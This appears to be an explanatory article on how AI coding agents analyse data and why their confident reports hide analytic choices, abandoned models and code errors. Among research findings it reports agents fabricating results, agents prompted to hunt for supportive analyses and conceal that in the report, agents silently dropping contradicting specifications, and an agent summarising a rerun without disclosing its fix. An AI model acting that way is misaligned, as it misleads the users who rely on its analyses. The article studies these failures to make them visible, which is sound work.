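# Data analysis by AI coding agents: why confident results are hard to inspect, and how the investigation can be made visible

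## What does a coding agent do with a dataset, and how much of it does the report show?

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code in a loop, basing each step on the output of the last. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. People increasingly use such agents to analyse data. A user supplies files and a question in ordinary language, and receives a finished report with figures, statistical tests and a conclusion. *Coding agents for data analysis* (Simon Willison, 2026) describes a three-hour workshop that taught data journalists to explore, analyse and clean data with such agents.

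The report is a small part of what the agent produces. Each run also leaves a trace, the full log of messages, reasoning text, commands, code and outputs, which most readers never see. This matters because nearly every analysis involves analytic choices, decisions that could reasonably have been made differently, such as which records to leave out. Readers who cannot see those choices cannot judge how much the conclusion depends on them.

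*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the agent's loop as a short algorithm. Ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, keeps a history that starts with the user's task. The harness sends this history to the model, which returns a response. If the response contains a tool call, such as a request to run a command or edit a file, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the history and queries the model again. This can repeat many times. When a response contains no tool call, the loop ends and the harness returns that response as the final answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave their agents a Python session, a command line and a file editor, and capped each run at 250 messages or 60 minutes. The user typically reads the last message and any files the agent saved.

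### One run, from prompt to write-up

In this invented example, an online shop shows 400 users a new version of a web page and another 400 the old one. The owner gives an agent three data files and asks whether the new page increased purchases.

The agent starts by listing the files and printing the first few rows of each. One file records which page each user saw and when, another lists purchases, and a third describes the accounts. The owner didn't specify how long after a visit a purchase still counts, so the agent picks a window of 14 days. It then deletes duplicate rows, converts dates from text, and marks each user as a buyer or a non-buyer. Within 14 days of their visit, 60 new-page users and 44 old-page users bought something.

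For its first model the agent uses a two-sided two-proportion z-test, a standard way to compare two percentages. The test divides the difference between the two purchase rates by the amount of random variation one would expect in that difference:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the purchase rates on the new and old page, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of users, and $p$ is the purchase rate of both groups together. With rates of 15% and 11%, and 13% overall, $z$ is 0.04 / 0.0238, or about 1.68. The p-value is 0.093, which means that if the two pages sold equally well, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up about 9% of the time. Many researchers call a result statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05, so by that convention this difference is not significant.

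Next the agent tries to join the accounts file to the rest, and the script crashes because one file stores account numbers as text and the other as numbers. The agent reads the error message, converts the column and runs the script again. The joined table shows that ten of the old-page accounts belong to the shop's own staff. Six of the ten bought something within 7 days, and the other four bought nothing in the fortnight. Staff are not ordinary customers, so the agent removes all ten and fits its second model, which compares 60 buyers out of 400 on the new page with 38 out of 390 on the old page. The p-value falls to 0.025. The agent also tries a 7-day window, once with the staff accounts and once without. In that window, 52 new-page users and 40 old-page users bought something.

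| Window | Users | New page | Old page | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | All | 60/400 (15.0%) | 44/400 (11.0%) | 4.0 points | 0.093 |
| 14 days | Staff removed | 60/400 (15.0%) | 38/390 (9.7%) | 5.3 points | 0.025 |
| 7 days | All | 52/400 (13.0%) | 40/400 (10.0%) | 3.0 points | 0.18 |
| 7 days | Staff removed | 52/400 (13.0%) | 34/390 (8.7%) | 4.3 points | 0.053 |

Finally, the agent draws a bar chart comparing 15.0% with 9.7% and writes a paragraph saying that, with staff accounts excluded, the new page significantly increased purchases (p = 0.025).

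That paragraph is misleading, even though its numbers are accurate and it is reasonable to remove staff and use a 14-day window. The owner will take the p-value of 0.025 as the strength of the evidence, but three of the agent's four tests missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The new page did better in all four, by between 3.0 and 5.3 percentage points, so the direction of the result looks fairly stable. The result is statistically significant only with staff removed and a 14-day window. Even if the owner agrees with removing staff, the p-value is 0.025 for one window and 0.053 for the other, a modest difference in evidence that happens to cross the threshold.

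### Four layers of an analysis

The owner might want to see the agent's code, the choices it made, the analyses it tried and dropped, and how it weighed the evidence. Readers see much more of some of these than of others.

Code is the easiest part of an investigation to get. Bertran and colleagues required their agents to submit analysis code with a narrative report. But the delivered script is often a tidied final version. In the invented run, it might contain one line that filters out staff accounts and nothing about the 7-day window.

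Reports show only some of the decisions made in an analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used language models to extract the decisions from the scripts of 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of the same dataset about soccer referees, then checked how many were visible in the written reports alone. About 64% were visible for agents and 53% for humans. When the prose mentioned a decision, it agreed with the code 92% of the time for agents and 85% for humans. Some 7 to 9% of decisions were "silent", meaning that the code carried them out but no statement in the report referred to them. That is much smaller than the share missing from the prose, presumably because reports mention many decisions too loosely for anyone to reconstruct them. Agents did slightly better than humans, but 19 human analyses are a small sample, and all the agent analyses came from one model, Claude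 Sonnet 4.5.

Balaji and colleagues worked from the scripts that analysts delivered, so their figures leave out anything an analyst tried and then deleted. These deleted attempts are the third layer, which a report is most likely to omit entirely and which can be by far the largest. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 statistical models, ten in each of ten rounds, and then select one to report. They point out that the selected analysis can use standard methods, reasonable controls and reproducible code and still be unusual among the analyses the agent could have reported, which a reader could not tell from the report alone.

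The weighing of evidence is the step from a set of numbers to a verdict, and it can vary while the numbers stay the same. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an agent whose verdicts shifted when it was told to look for confirming results, although its estimates did not. In the web-page run, this layer would be the agent's reasons for treating 0.025 as the answer and the other three results as background. The report gives the conclusion but not the reasons, so the owner cannot tell whether the agent had good ones (14 days gives slow buyers time to return, say) or may have chosen the result because it looked like a finding.

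### Reproducible and inspectable

An analysis is reproducible if applying the described method to the same data gives the same result. It is inspectable if an outsider can find out what the analyst did, what they tried and dropped, and why they drew their conclusion. People often assume that a reproducible analysis is also inspectable.

The shop's analysis is reproducible, in that anyone who runs the final script on the three files will always get 0.025. But they won't see the 7-day results, because the script no longer computes them.

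A reader who only re-ran the code would get the same two rates and feel reassured, but would also miss a possible problem with the staff accounts. All ten were in the old-page group. If the shop had assigned users to pages at random, ten accounts would all land on the same page only about once in 500 tries. Perhaps staff always saw the old page, or perhaps the accounts file fails to flag staff who saw the new one. In the second case, the agent has removed staff from only one group, and the comparison is no longer fair. A reader who knew that the exclusion removed ten accounts from one page and none from the other could ask about this straight away.

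### Forking paths among human analysts

This problem is older than AI. The statisticians Gelman and Loken named it in *The garden of forking paths* (2013), and most later work uses their term. Forking paths are the many analyses that different choices would have produced from the same data.

Their central claim is that an analyst can run a single test in good faith and still get a p-value that shouldn't be taken at face value. They write a pre-planned test as $T(y; \phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ is the choices about exclusions, coding and models, all fixed in advance. They think researchers usually run $T(y; \phi(y))$ instead, where the choices depend on the data. This differs from fishing, in which the analyst runs many tests and reports the best. The agent in the web-page example was fishing, or close to it, because it ran four tests and reported the smallest p-value.

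Now suppose the agent had run only one test. It looks through the data, notices the staff accounts, removes them and gets a p-value of 0.025. It might not have checked for staff if the first count had already shown a clear win for the new page. If so, different data would have led to a different test. That matters because a p-value measures how often a procedure would produce a result this extreme across many hypothetical datasets, and the procedure includes whatever the analyst would have done with those other datasets. The 5% rate of false alarms holds for a test fixed beforehand and may not hold for this one.

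Gelman and Loken add that multiplicity would be a much smaller problem when real differences and samples are large and measurement is precise. If the new page had doubled purchases, all four tests would have given the same result, and the choices would hardly have mattered.

Many-analyst studies measure how much analyses differ when independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams tested whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates (the other variables a model adjusts for). The analysts'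 expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain the spread in estimates, and peer ratings of quality did not account for it either.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 73 teams and a harder question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They promised every team co-authorship whatever it found, to remove the incentive to produce a striking result, and teams submitted their plans before running their models. The teams still produced 1,253 estimates that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and said the data could not test it in 12.

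To explain the variation, the organisers catalogued 107 common decisions. The research-design decisions among them accounted for only 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results. The organisers suspect that much of the rest comes from choices so small that researchers do not notice making them. Teams also weighed their evidence differently. The share of a team's own results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the differences in conclusions.

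How much of this disagreement is really about method? Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the soccer study and argue that the teams diverged mainly because the research question was unclear. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar objection to the immigration study: with several measures of immigration and six of policy support, the teams were testing several hypotheses. These objections seem right as far as they go, and they make the results less alarming for social science as a whole. They offer less comfort to someone who delegates an analysis. Deciding what a loosely worded question means is itself an analytic choice, and the shop owner who asked whether the page "increased purchases" handed that choice to the agent. (Experiments with AI analysts have also fixed the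 quantity of interest in advance, and the analysts still disagreed.)

The most representative evidence from human analysts shows less disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) had at least five analysts reanalyse one claim from each study in a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. So in a typical published study, the estimated effect size varies quite a lot between analysts. The conclusion usually holds, but there is roughly a one in four chance that a different competent analyst would not have reached it.

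A multiverse analysis maps these paths by running all or many defensible combinations of analytic choices and reporting the spread of results. The table for the web-page example is a small multiverse, with two windows and two rules about staff giving four combinations. Ten choices with two options each would give 1,024. The method only covers choices that somebody thought to list, which is a real limit if Breznau and colleagues are right that some choices go unnoticed.

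The immigration data also led to a continuing dispute that reproducing the results did not settle. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reexamined the teams' results and concluded that pro-immigration teams chose models that gave more positive estimates, and anti-immigration teams the reverse. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced those numbers but argued that the finding depends on a coding error that effectively dropped 80 data points from four teams, and on questionable choices about the outcome measure and the weighting. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and stand by their conclusions. Both sides accept that the numbers can be reproduced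 but disagree about whether the choices behind them were right. The critics could dispute those choices only because they could see them.

### What agents change

Agents make it faster and much cheaper to analyze the same dataset in many ways. According to Bertran and colleagues, a many-analyst study with humans takes months or years to coordinate. In the experiments of Miao and colleagues, one complete agent analysis took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Participants in Willison's workshop used $23 of Codex tokens in total. A person can therefore request twenty analyses in an afternoon and keep the one they like best, and an agent can try dozens of models in a single run without being asked to.

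An agent's report also reads fluently whether or not the analysis was careful. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues saw some agents write confident reports with entirely made-up results. A polished methods section from a human analyst at least suggests that somebody spent time on the problem, but an agent can write an equally polished one in seconds.

Posit, a software company that builds its own data-analysis agent, sees a mismatch between how developers optimise models and what data analysis requires. Frontier models push tasks towards completion, which works well in software development, where an agent can write tests and use the results to correct itself. An analysis seldom comes with such a check. The web-page script, for example, ran without errors under all four combinations of choices, and nothing in its output marked one as the right place to stop. *Forking paths in LLMs for data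 analysis*, a post by Jessica on Gelman's blog, suggests that some resistance to language models as analysts comes from a fear of more mindless analysis, in which data go into a black box and answers come out. It also raises the possibility of assistants that track assumptions and uncertainties and interrupt the analyst with them at the right moment.

Agents usually leave a fuller record of their work than people do. Human analysts seldom record all the statistical models they discard, and according to Breznau and colleagues, they make many choices without noticing. An agent's harness has to store commands and outputs because the language model needs that history to continue. In the invented run, the shop owner could find both 7-day results in the trace, a few screens above the final answer.

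## How far do the conclusions depend on choices the report leaves out?

In the web-page example, two small choices moved the p-value from 0.18 to 0.025. That example is invented, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. Several researchers have tested this by giving many agents the same data and question and comparing the answers. On a tightly described task, repeated runs produced different numbers but mostly the same conclusion. When researchers told agents to look for support for the hypothesis, the share of runs that backed it rose by tens of percentage points. In another experiment, giving agents opposing beliefs was enough to produce opposing results, which reviewers mostly accepted.

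### Running the same prompt again

The simplest test is to repeat an analysis without changing anything. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, using 3,718 real records in 12 yearly files with inconsistent names and missing values. The task had five steps: combine the files, flag anyone who had already held the same post, work out each department's yearly reappointment rate, regress that rate on the number of appointments, and plot the result. The instructions left some details open, as a manager's instructions to a junior analyst might.

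Cui and Alexander tried two ways of prompting (all five steps at once, or one at a time) and four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They ran each of the 48 combinations ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

Runs with identical settings often produced different numbers, even at temperature zero, where randomness should be lowest. The estimated slopes varied in size and sign, and they fell into clusters, which suggests that the models were analyzing the data in a few distinct ways. Most of the differences arose while preparing the data, where someone who saw only the regression would have no reason to look. Sorting the records differently changed which one counted as a person's first appointment, and treating missing department names differently changed which rows reached the regression.

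The conclusion was much more stable than the numbers. Most runs gave a t-statistic near zero, in line with a human analyst's result. (A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as significant.) When the models worked one step at a time, no run gave a t-statistic above 2. When they received all the steps together, a few configurations produced values that someone could read as significant. Cui and Alexander don't report how often the conclusion changed, but such changes seem to have been rare.

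The conclusion would probably have changed more often if the typical result had been closer to the threshold. The models also wrote each script in a single attempt, whereas a coding agent can read its output and try again. This would let an agent fix some errors, but it would also let the results influence what the agent tried next.

A smaller experiment found a wide spread even with the method fixed. The economist Scott Cunningham had 15 separate agents analyse one Brazilian dataset with the same estimator, in five software packages. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of his newsletter, the agents agreed on the comparison group and other structural choices but not on which covariates to include. The standard deviation of their estimates was 0.442, more than twice the average standard error they reported, which was 0.185. A standard error covers only the uncertainty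 from having a limited sample, so a reader of any one report would have seen no sign of the spread between agents.

### Changing the instructions

Bertran and colleagues had their agents run the full analysis loop and told them exactly what quantity to estimate. The agents still had to decide how to clean the data, which covariates to include and which model to fit. The first of the three tasks used the soccer-referee data from the human many-analyst study. The second used a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, to test whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third used decades of American election surveys to test whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked among people who watch more television news.

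The experiment produced 4,946 runs across four models and the three tasks. On the election surveys, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that passed a later quality check. The agents differed in how many covariates they used, which type of regression they ran, how they calculated standard errors and whether they pooled survey years. Differences in the question being answered, the main objection to the human studies, can't explain this spread.

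Bertran and colleagues also varied the persona, an instruction that gives an agent a viewpoint. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full transcript of every run, scored the run on 13 aspects of method and reporting, and decided whether it was valid.

| Persona | What the instruction added | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
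| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most supportive defensible analysis | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, with more pressure and an order not to mention this in the report | 57% |

On all three tasks, agents supported the hypothesis least often under the negative persona and most often under the strong confirmation-seeking one. The gap was 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Most of it came from the two confirmation-seeking personas, and moving from the negative to the positive persona made only a modest difference. These gaps therefore measure how far a determined user can shift the verdict, and ordinary runs with a neutral prompt would differ by less.

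The auditor caught some of this. It rejected a third of all runs for faults such as made-up results, estimates of the wrong quantity and missing measures of uncertainty. It also often found that confirmation-seeking agents had searched through specifications and overclaimed. Dropping the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. Bertran and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the figures of 34 and 66 points before or after this screening, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

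The auditor's rejection rate also varied a lot by model. It rejected more than 80% of the confirmation-seeking runs by Qwen3 Coder, but only 32 to 39% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap may reflect real differences in quality, but the auditor was itself a Claude model, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to evaluate such auditors is an open question.

The prompt is also part of the method. Agents given the strong confirmation-seeking persona, for example, were told not to fabricate anything, so a report could contain accurate numbers and working code but leave out the instruction that best explained its conclusion. Bertran and colleagues want analysts to disclose their exact prompts along with their code and data.

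Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so the choices missing from the written method had little effect on the answer, at least for that analysis.

### How a stated belief changes the analysis

An agent can produce a slanted result without being asked for a particular one. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions: how immigration changes support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria influences body mass index. On immigration, one persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher laws and the other was a scientist who wanted much looser ones. Both had instructions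 to analyse the data rigorously. The researchers ran 20 agents for each persona on each question, 160 in all, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

On all four questions, the reported results differed in the direction of the assigned beliefs. On immigration, the two groups estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point, and their average estimates differed by 0.020, or two percentage points. Miao and colleagues also found a gap when they used Codex instead, and when they fixed in advance which quantity to estimate.

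They then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which should remove any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, which is strong evidence that choices alone can create a disagreement. This gap was well under half the original, perhaps because the real data contain patterns whose direction depends on how one measures immigration.

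In the logs, the two sides' results were nearly identical in the first of each agent's ten rounds of modelling. The slant came in as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, which moved the two sides apart, and the gap widened further when each agent made its final pick.

For example, two agents assigned opposite beliefs about immigration found a similar small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the model "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to add controls for country and survey year. Those controls are reasonable, and a reviewer might well have suggested them. The problem is that the pro-immigration agent looked for a flaw when the result went against its assigned belief, while the other agent accepted a similar result.

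The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Some models used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad), and others used the flow (recent net migration). With other choices held equal, using stocks multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, and using flows multiplied them by 5.3. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows. Both measures are sensible readings of "immigration", but readers of a report that names only one can't tell that the other tends to produce the opposite answer.

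Cunningham saw something similar with 300 Claude agents that estimated how minimum wages affect employment. According to the summary in Personal Learnings, agents with a prompt that leaned towards job losses switched to a different estimator, extended the period to cover federal increases, and replaced a yes-or-no measure of the policy with a continuous one. These changes made the estimates more negative and changed which population they described.

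Bertran and colleagues found that a stated belief had only a modest effect, while Miao and colleagues found a large one. The difference may come from how much the agents searched, though neither experiment tested this directly. Miao and colleagues required 100 models from every agent and told it to recall its perspective at the start of each round, while Bertran and colleagues required neither. If this explanation is right, a user's opinion does little harm in a short analysis and more in a long one, which would fit the near-zero gap in the first round.

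### Why reviewing one report at a time misses the problem

Miao and colleagues also checked whether reviewers would notice anything wrong. An AI reviewer, Codex with GPT-5.4, looked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%), and its pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. People with PhD-level statistical training then reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers per analysis, without knowing that an AI had produced them. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis.

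The human reviewers agreed with each other less than that figure suggests. In their individual judgments, they failed about 31% of analyses, and they often disagreed about which ones. The standard was also fairly lenient, because an analysis passed if a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable approach. Some of the approved analyses may well have been weak, but weak work on one side doesn't explain the results, because analyses from both sides passed at similar rates.

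The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as the methods section of a published paper, but not the other 99 models. More skill or time would not have fixed this. Suppose one user runs an agent once and reports the result, while another runs it a hundred times and reports the run she likes best. The two could hand in identical reports, and no reader could tell which result had been picked from a hundred. Yet the first report is some evidence of what a typical analysis would find, while the second shows only that at least one analysis in a hundred came out that way.

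A small calculation shows how easy it is to find such a run. If a fraction $q$ of defensible analyses supports a claim, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs supports it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If only 5% of defensible analyses support a claim, the chance that at least one run supports it is 64% with 20 runs and more than 99% with 100. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 20 runs cost about $34 and 100 cost $168.

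In their immigration data, they pooled every model that the agents had logged, including runs with a neutral persona, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The middle 95% of the Z statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error) ran from −5.3 to 2.9, which leaves roughly 110 approved analyses above 2.9 and another 110 below −5.3. Someone who wanted to show that immigration strengthens support for welfare, or that it weakens it, would have about a hundred apparently strong results to choose from.

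The middle 95% of the estimated effects spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. A confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from having one sample of people, so on this question it left out the larger source of uncertainty, the choice of analysis. The exact ratio depends on how the agents searched. Miao and colleagues had told them to vary outcomes, samples and methods, and an agent without that instruction might try a narrower range of analyses.

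Letting the reviewer read the transcript of a run helps with part of the problem. The auditor in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues had whole transcripts, where it could see an agent trying one specification after another, and it rejected confirmation-seeking runs more than twice as often as the others. But a transcript covers only one run, so a user who throws away 19 runs and submits the twentieth can include a complete transcript that doesn't reveal the other 19.

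### Looking for p-hacking in 651 finished papers

P-hacking that can't be detected in a single report might be detectable across many. Researchers who p-hack try different analyses until the p-value drops below 0.05. If many stop as soon as they succeed, a large collection of papers should contain a suspicious number of p-values just below 0.05.

Cunningham looked for this pattern in papers from APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), a project in which AI agents write complete economics papers. The opening of his post, reproduced in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, describes 651 papers that agents wrote without human guidance, using real data to estimate the effects of policies. Such papers leave the agents many choices. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI One-Shot Papers*, found that 64.2% of 592 papers on the platform used difference-in-differences or a close relative. This method compares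 how outcomes changed where a policy took effect with how they changed elsewhere. The method is easy to run, but choosing a fair comparison group takes judgement.

On 27 March 2026 Cunningham reported an excess of t-statistics at 2 and read it as a sign of p-hacking. He withdrew the claim three days later. Personal Learnings recounts that a reader's question led him to realise he had calculated the t-statistics from rounded numbers. If an estimate is 0.016 and its standard error is 0.012, the true t-statistic is about 1.3. But a paper that rounds to two decimal places prints 0.02 and 0.01, which give exactly 2. Many small estimates end up with the same t-statistic this way. When Cunningham dropped the results that were exactly 2, his measure of bunching fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means no excess.

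The corrected result shows no sign of p-hacking in the APE papers. The agents may still have p-hacked, because the test detects only some kinds. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, distinguishes slow from fast p-hacking. In slow p-hacking, each change to the analysis moves the p-value a little, so the first significant result tends to land just below 0.05. In fast p-hacking, each attempt gives a very different p-value, so the first significant one could land anywhere below 0.05. The blog compares two literatures in which p-hacking has raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, and only the one with slow p-hacking has p-values bunched just below 0.05.

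Pooling every p-value in a set of papers makes the test even less sensitive. Many of those p-values belong to side results that nobody had reason to manipulate, and they dilute the ones that matter. Simonsohn (2015), in *Falsely Reassuring*, warned against being reassured by such collections.

Agents seem well suited to the fast kind. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, they switched between outcomes, measures of immigration and groups of countries. A single switch like this can change a p-value drastically. The agents also chose from a finished list of 100 models, so they didn't need to stop at the first significant one. An agent that worked this way could be highly selective without leaving any bunching. To find out whether the APE agents did so, someone would have to look at the analyses they dropped.

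### Do human analysts vary as much?

One might object that none of this is new, since human teams also reach conflicting conclusions from the same data. In many ways the comparison holds. Bertran and colleagues found a wide spread of results, as the human studies had, and in both cases analysts' prior beliefs alone explained little of it. On immigration, the gap between teams with opposing views in the human study was 0.028, so the agents' gap of 0.020 was 72% as large. (Auspurg and Brüderl dispute that the human gap reflects ideology, so this benchmark is shakier than it looks.)

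Some evidence suggests that people select which results to report more than agents do. Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by 42 human teams with their pool of agent analyses. They found that 13.5% of the human results fell in the most extreme 5% of the pool, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the human results were typical of it. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with selective reporting. The difference could also come from the teams' methods, since about a fifth of the human analyses relied on a type of model missing from the agents' pool. Either way, the comparison gives little reason to think that a single human analysis is safer than a single agent analysis.

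The average Z statistics of the two opposing groups differed by 5.7 for the agents, compared with 0.6 for the human teams, even though the agents' estimates were slightly closer together. A Z statistic rises when the standard error falls, so the agents had apparently reported analyses that looked more precise. A reader would have seen confident, opposing answers from the agents, whereas the human teams' opposing answers were mostly tentative.

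The bigger difference is that anyone could see how far the 29 teams in the soccer study disagreed, because the organisers published all their results. A single person with an agent can produce 29 analyses and publish one. The variation might be just as large, but readers wouldn't see it. Ordinary science lies between the two. Researchers do drop results they dislike, but rival teams may publish the opposite finding, and each team has to do its own work.

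Searching for a favourable result used to take time, coding skill and enough statistical knowledge to justify each choice, which limited how far anyone could go. Agents reduce the need for all three, and they write a plausible rationale for whichever analysis the user keeps. They also make it easier to select a result by accident. A user who reruns an analysis because the first answer "looked wrong", and stops when the answer looks right, may not think of this as selective reporting.

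An agent's log can expose some of this selection. Cunningham notes in *Claude Code 50* that Claude Code's log includes the work it abandoned. Personal Learnings reports that he used such logs to find that agents studying the minimum wage had quietly dropped specifications that contradicted the answer in their prompt. A reader benefits only if the user shares the logs from every run.

An honest user can usefully run the agent twenty times and check that the answers agree. Cui and Alexander recommend doing this with models from at least two providers. But twenty runs of one model are not as independent as twenty separate teams. Bertran and colleagues point out that agents may favour different conventions from human analysts, overlook what a specialist would know, and share blind spots from their training. If every run makes the same questionable choice, the results could agree closely and all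 be wrong.

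## What mistakes can a clean report hide?

Two competent analysts can disagree about whether to use a 7-day or a 14-day window without either being wrong. Agents also make plain mistakes, such as leaving out patients the study should have included, and the resulting reports can look just as tidy.

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent for Clinical Data Analysis*, Wu, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent on a whole medical analysis. They used public data from an earlier study of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and compared the agent's work with the published results. They ran the agent in three modes, Chat, Code and Cowork. Cowork gives the agent the most freedom, including the choice of programming language.

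The researchers assessed five stages: proposing research questions, writing a statistical analysis plan, deciding which eyes to include, running the statistics and writing up the results. In nine runs the agent only proposed questions. In another nine it received three outcomes to study, wrote its own plan and carried it out. In the last nine it worked from a plan the investigators had written. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 finished.

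In all nine plans, the agent chose suitable statistical methods and named the main variables to adjust for, so a supervisor who read only the plans would have had little reason to worry.

### The 184 missing eyes

One outcome was how long an eye took to reach a score of at least 70 letters on a standard eye chart. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes for this outcome. When the agent wrote its own plan, all six runs in Chat and Code modes included only 5,794. Wu and colleagues traced the 184 missing eyes to a strict inequality in the code.

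Suppose a study should include every eye with a starting score of 60 or less (an invented cut-off). In code, `score <= 60` keeps the eyes that scored exactly 60, while `score < 60` drops them. Both run without an error. Because scores are whole numbers, a fair number of eyes can score exactly 60.

The main result hardly moved. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, whichever set of eyes the run had used. A median is the middle value, so imagine all 5,978 eyes lined up from fastest to slowest. Even if the 184 missing eyes all came from one end of the line, the middle would shift by only 92 places, or 1.5% of the line. (The real calculation also allows for patients who leave the study early, but the intuition is similar.)

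A report may print the figure 5,794, but a reader has nothing to compare it with. Wu and colleagues had the published analysis, but in ordinary use there is no correct analysis to check against. A user who repeated the run as a check would have got 5,794 again and felt reassured.

The error didn't change the median, but other results can be more sensitive. In the web-page example, removing just ten accounts made the result significant.

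### Sound plans, wrong code

The two best plans led to some of the worst code. One plan specified vision as a continuous measure, in steps of five letters. The script for that plan sorted vision into categories instead, and crashed. The agent fixed the script, reran it and summarised the second run without disclosing the fix or the rerun. Anyone who received the original script with the summary would have had results that the script could not produce.

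The most detailed plan excluded the number of injections from the model, but the code included it. That number grows during follow-up, so it partly reflects how the treatment is going. The resulting hazard ratio was 1.329, compared with 1.434 in the published analysis. A hazard ratio of 1.434 means that eyes starting five letters higher reached the 70-letter mark at a rate about 43% higher. The run with the vaguest plan included the right number of eyes and got a hazard ratio of 1.427.

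Better instructions fixed one problem but not the other. Given the investigators' plan, the agent included the right number of eyes in seven of the eight completed runs. The plan also said to leave out the number of injections and explained why, but the agent kept putting it into the model, and four of the eight hazard ratios came out 12 to 15% too low. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models follow instructions to do something more reliably than instructions to leave something out.

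Nine plans are too few to show that plan quality doesn't matter, and the test used only one agent and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. But two other papers offer similar evidence. *CausalDS* (2026) tested agents on causal problems they could solve from a written description and on others that required data files. On the harder of its two exams, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked near the top on the first kind and among the lowest on the second. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found implementation discrepancies in 72.1% of 800 runs on research tasks. So a reviewer who approves an agent's plan before it starts still knows little about the code that will follow.

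The write-ups mostly repeated these errors, since the numbers in the agent's results text nearly always matched the execution logs. Wu and colleagues rated eight of the 17 longer narratives fully satisfactory, and found a minor issue in seven and serious issues in two. One of those two reported that a drug was superior on an outcome where the published analysis had found no difference.

In the other serious case, the error was in the code. The agent had switched from R to Python and split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This reversed the direction of one result, and better starting vision appeared in the narrative as "paradoxically" linked to a shorter period of good vision. The mistake also raised the model's concordance, which measures how often it ranks a pair of patients correctly, from 0.749 to 0.867. That was the highest score of all the analyses, so choosing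 by concordance alone would have selected the faulty one.

### Why data leakage improves the score

Data leakage is a more common mistake that can raise a score. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how the data was collected, sampled or prepared. Typically, the model learns from information it won't have in real use.

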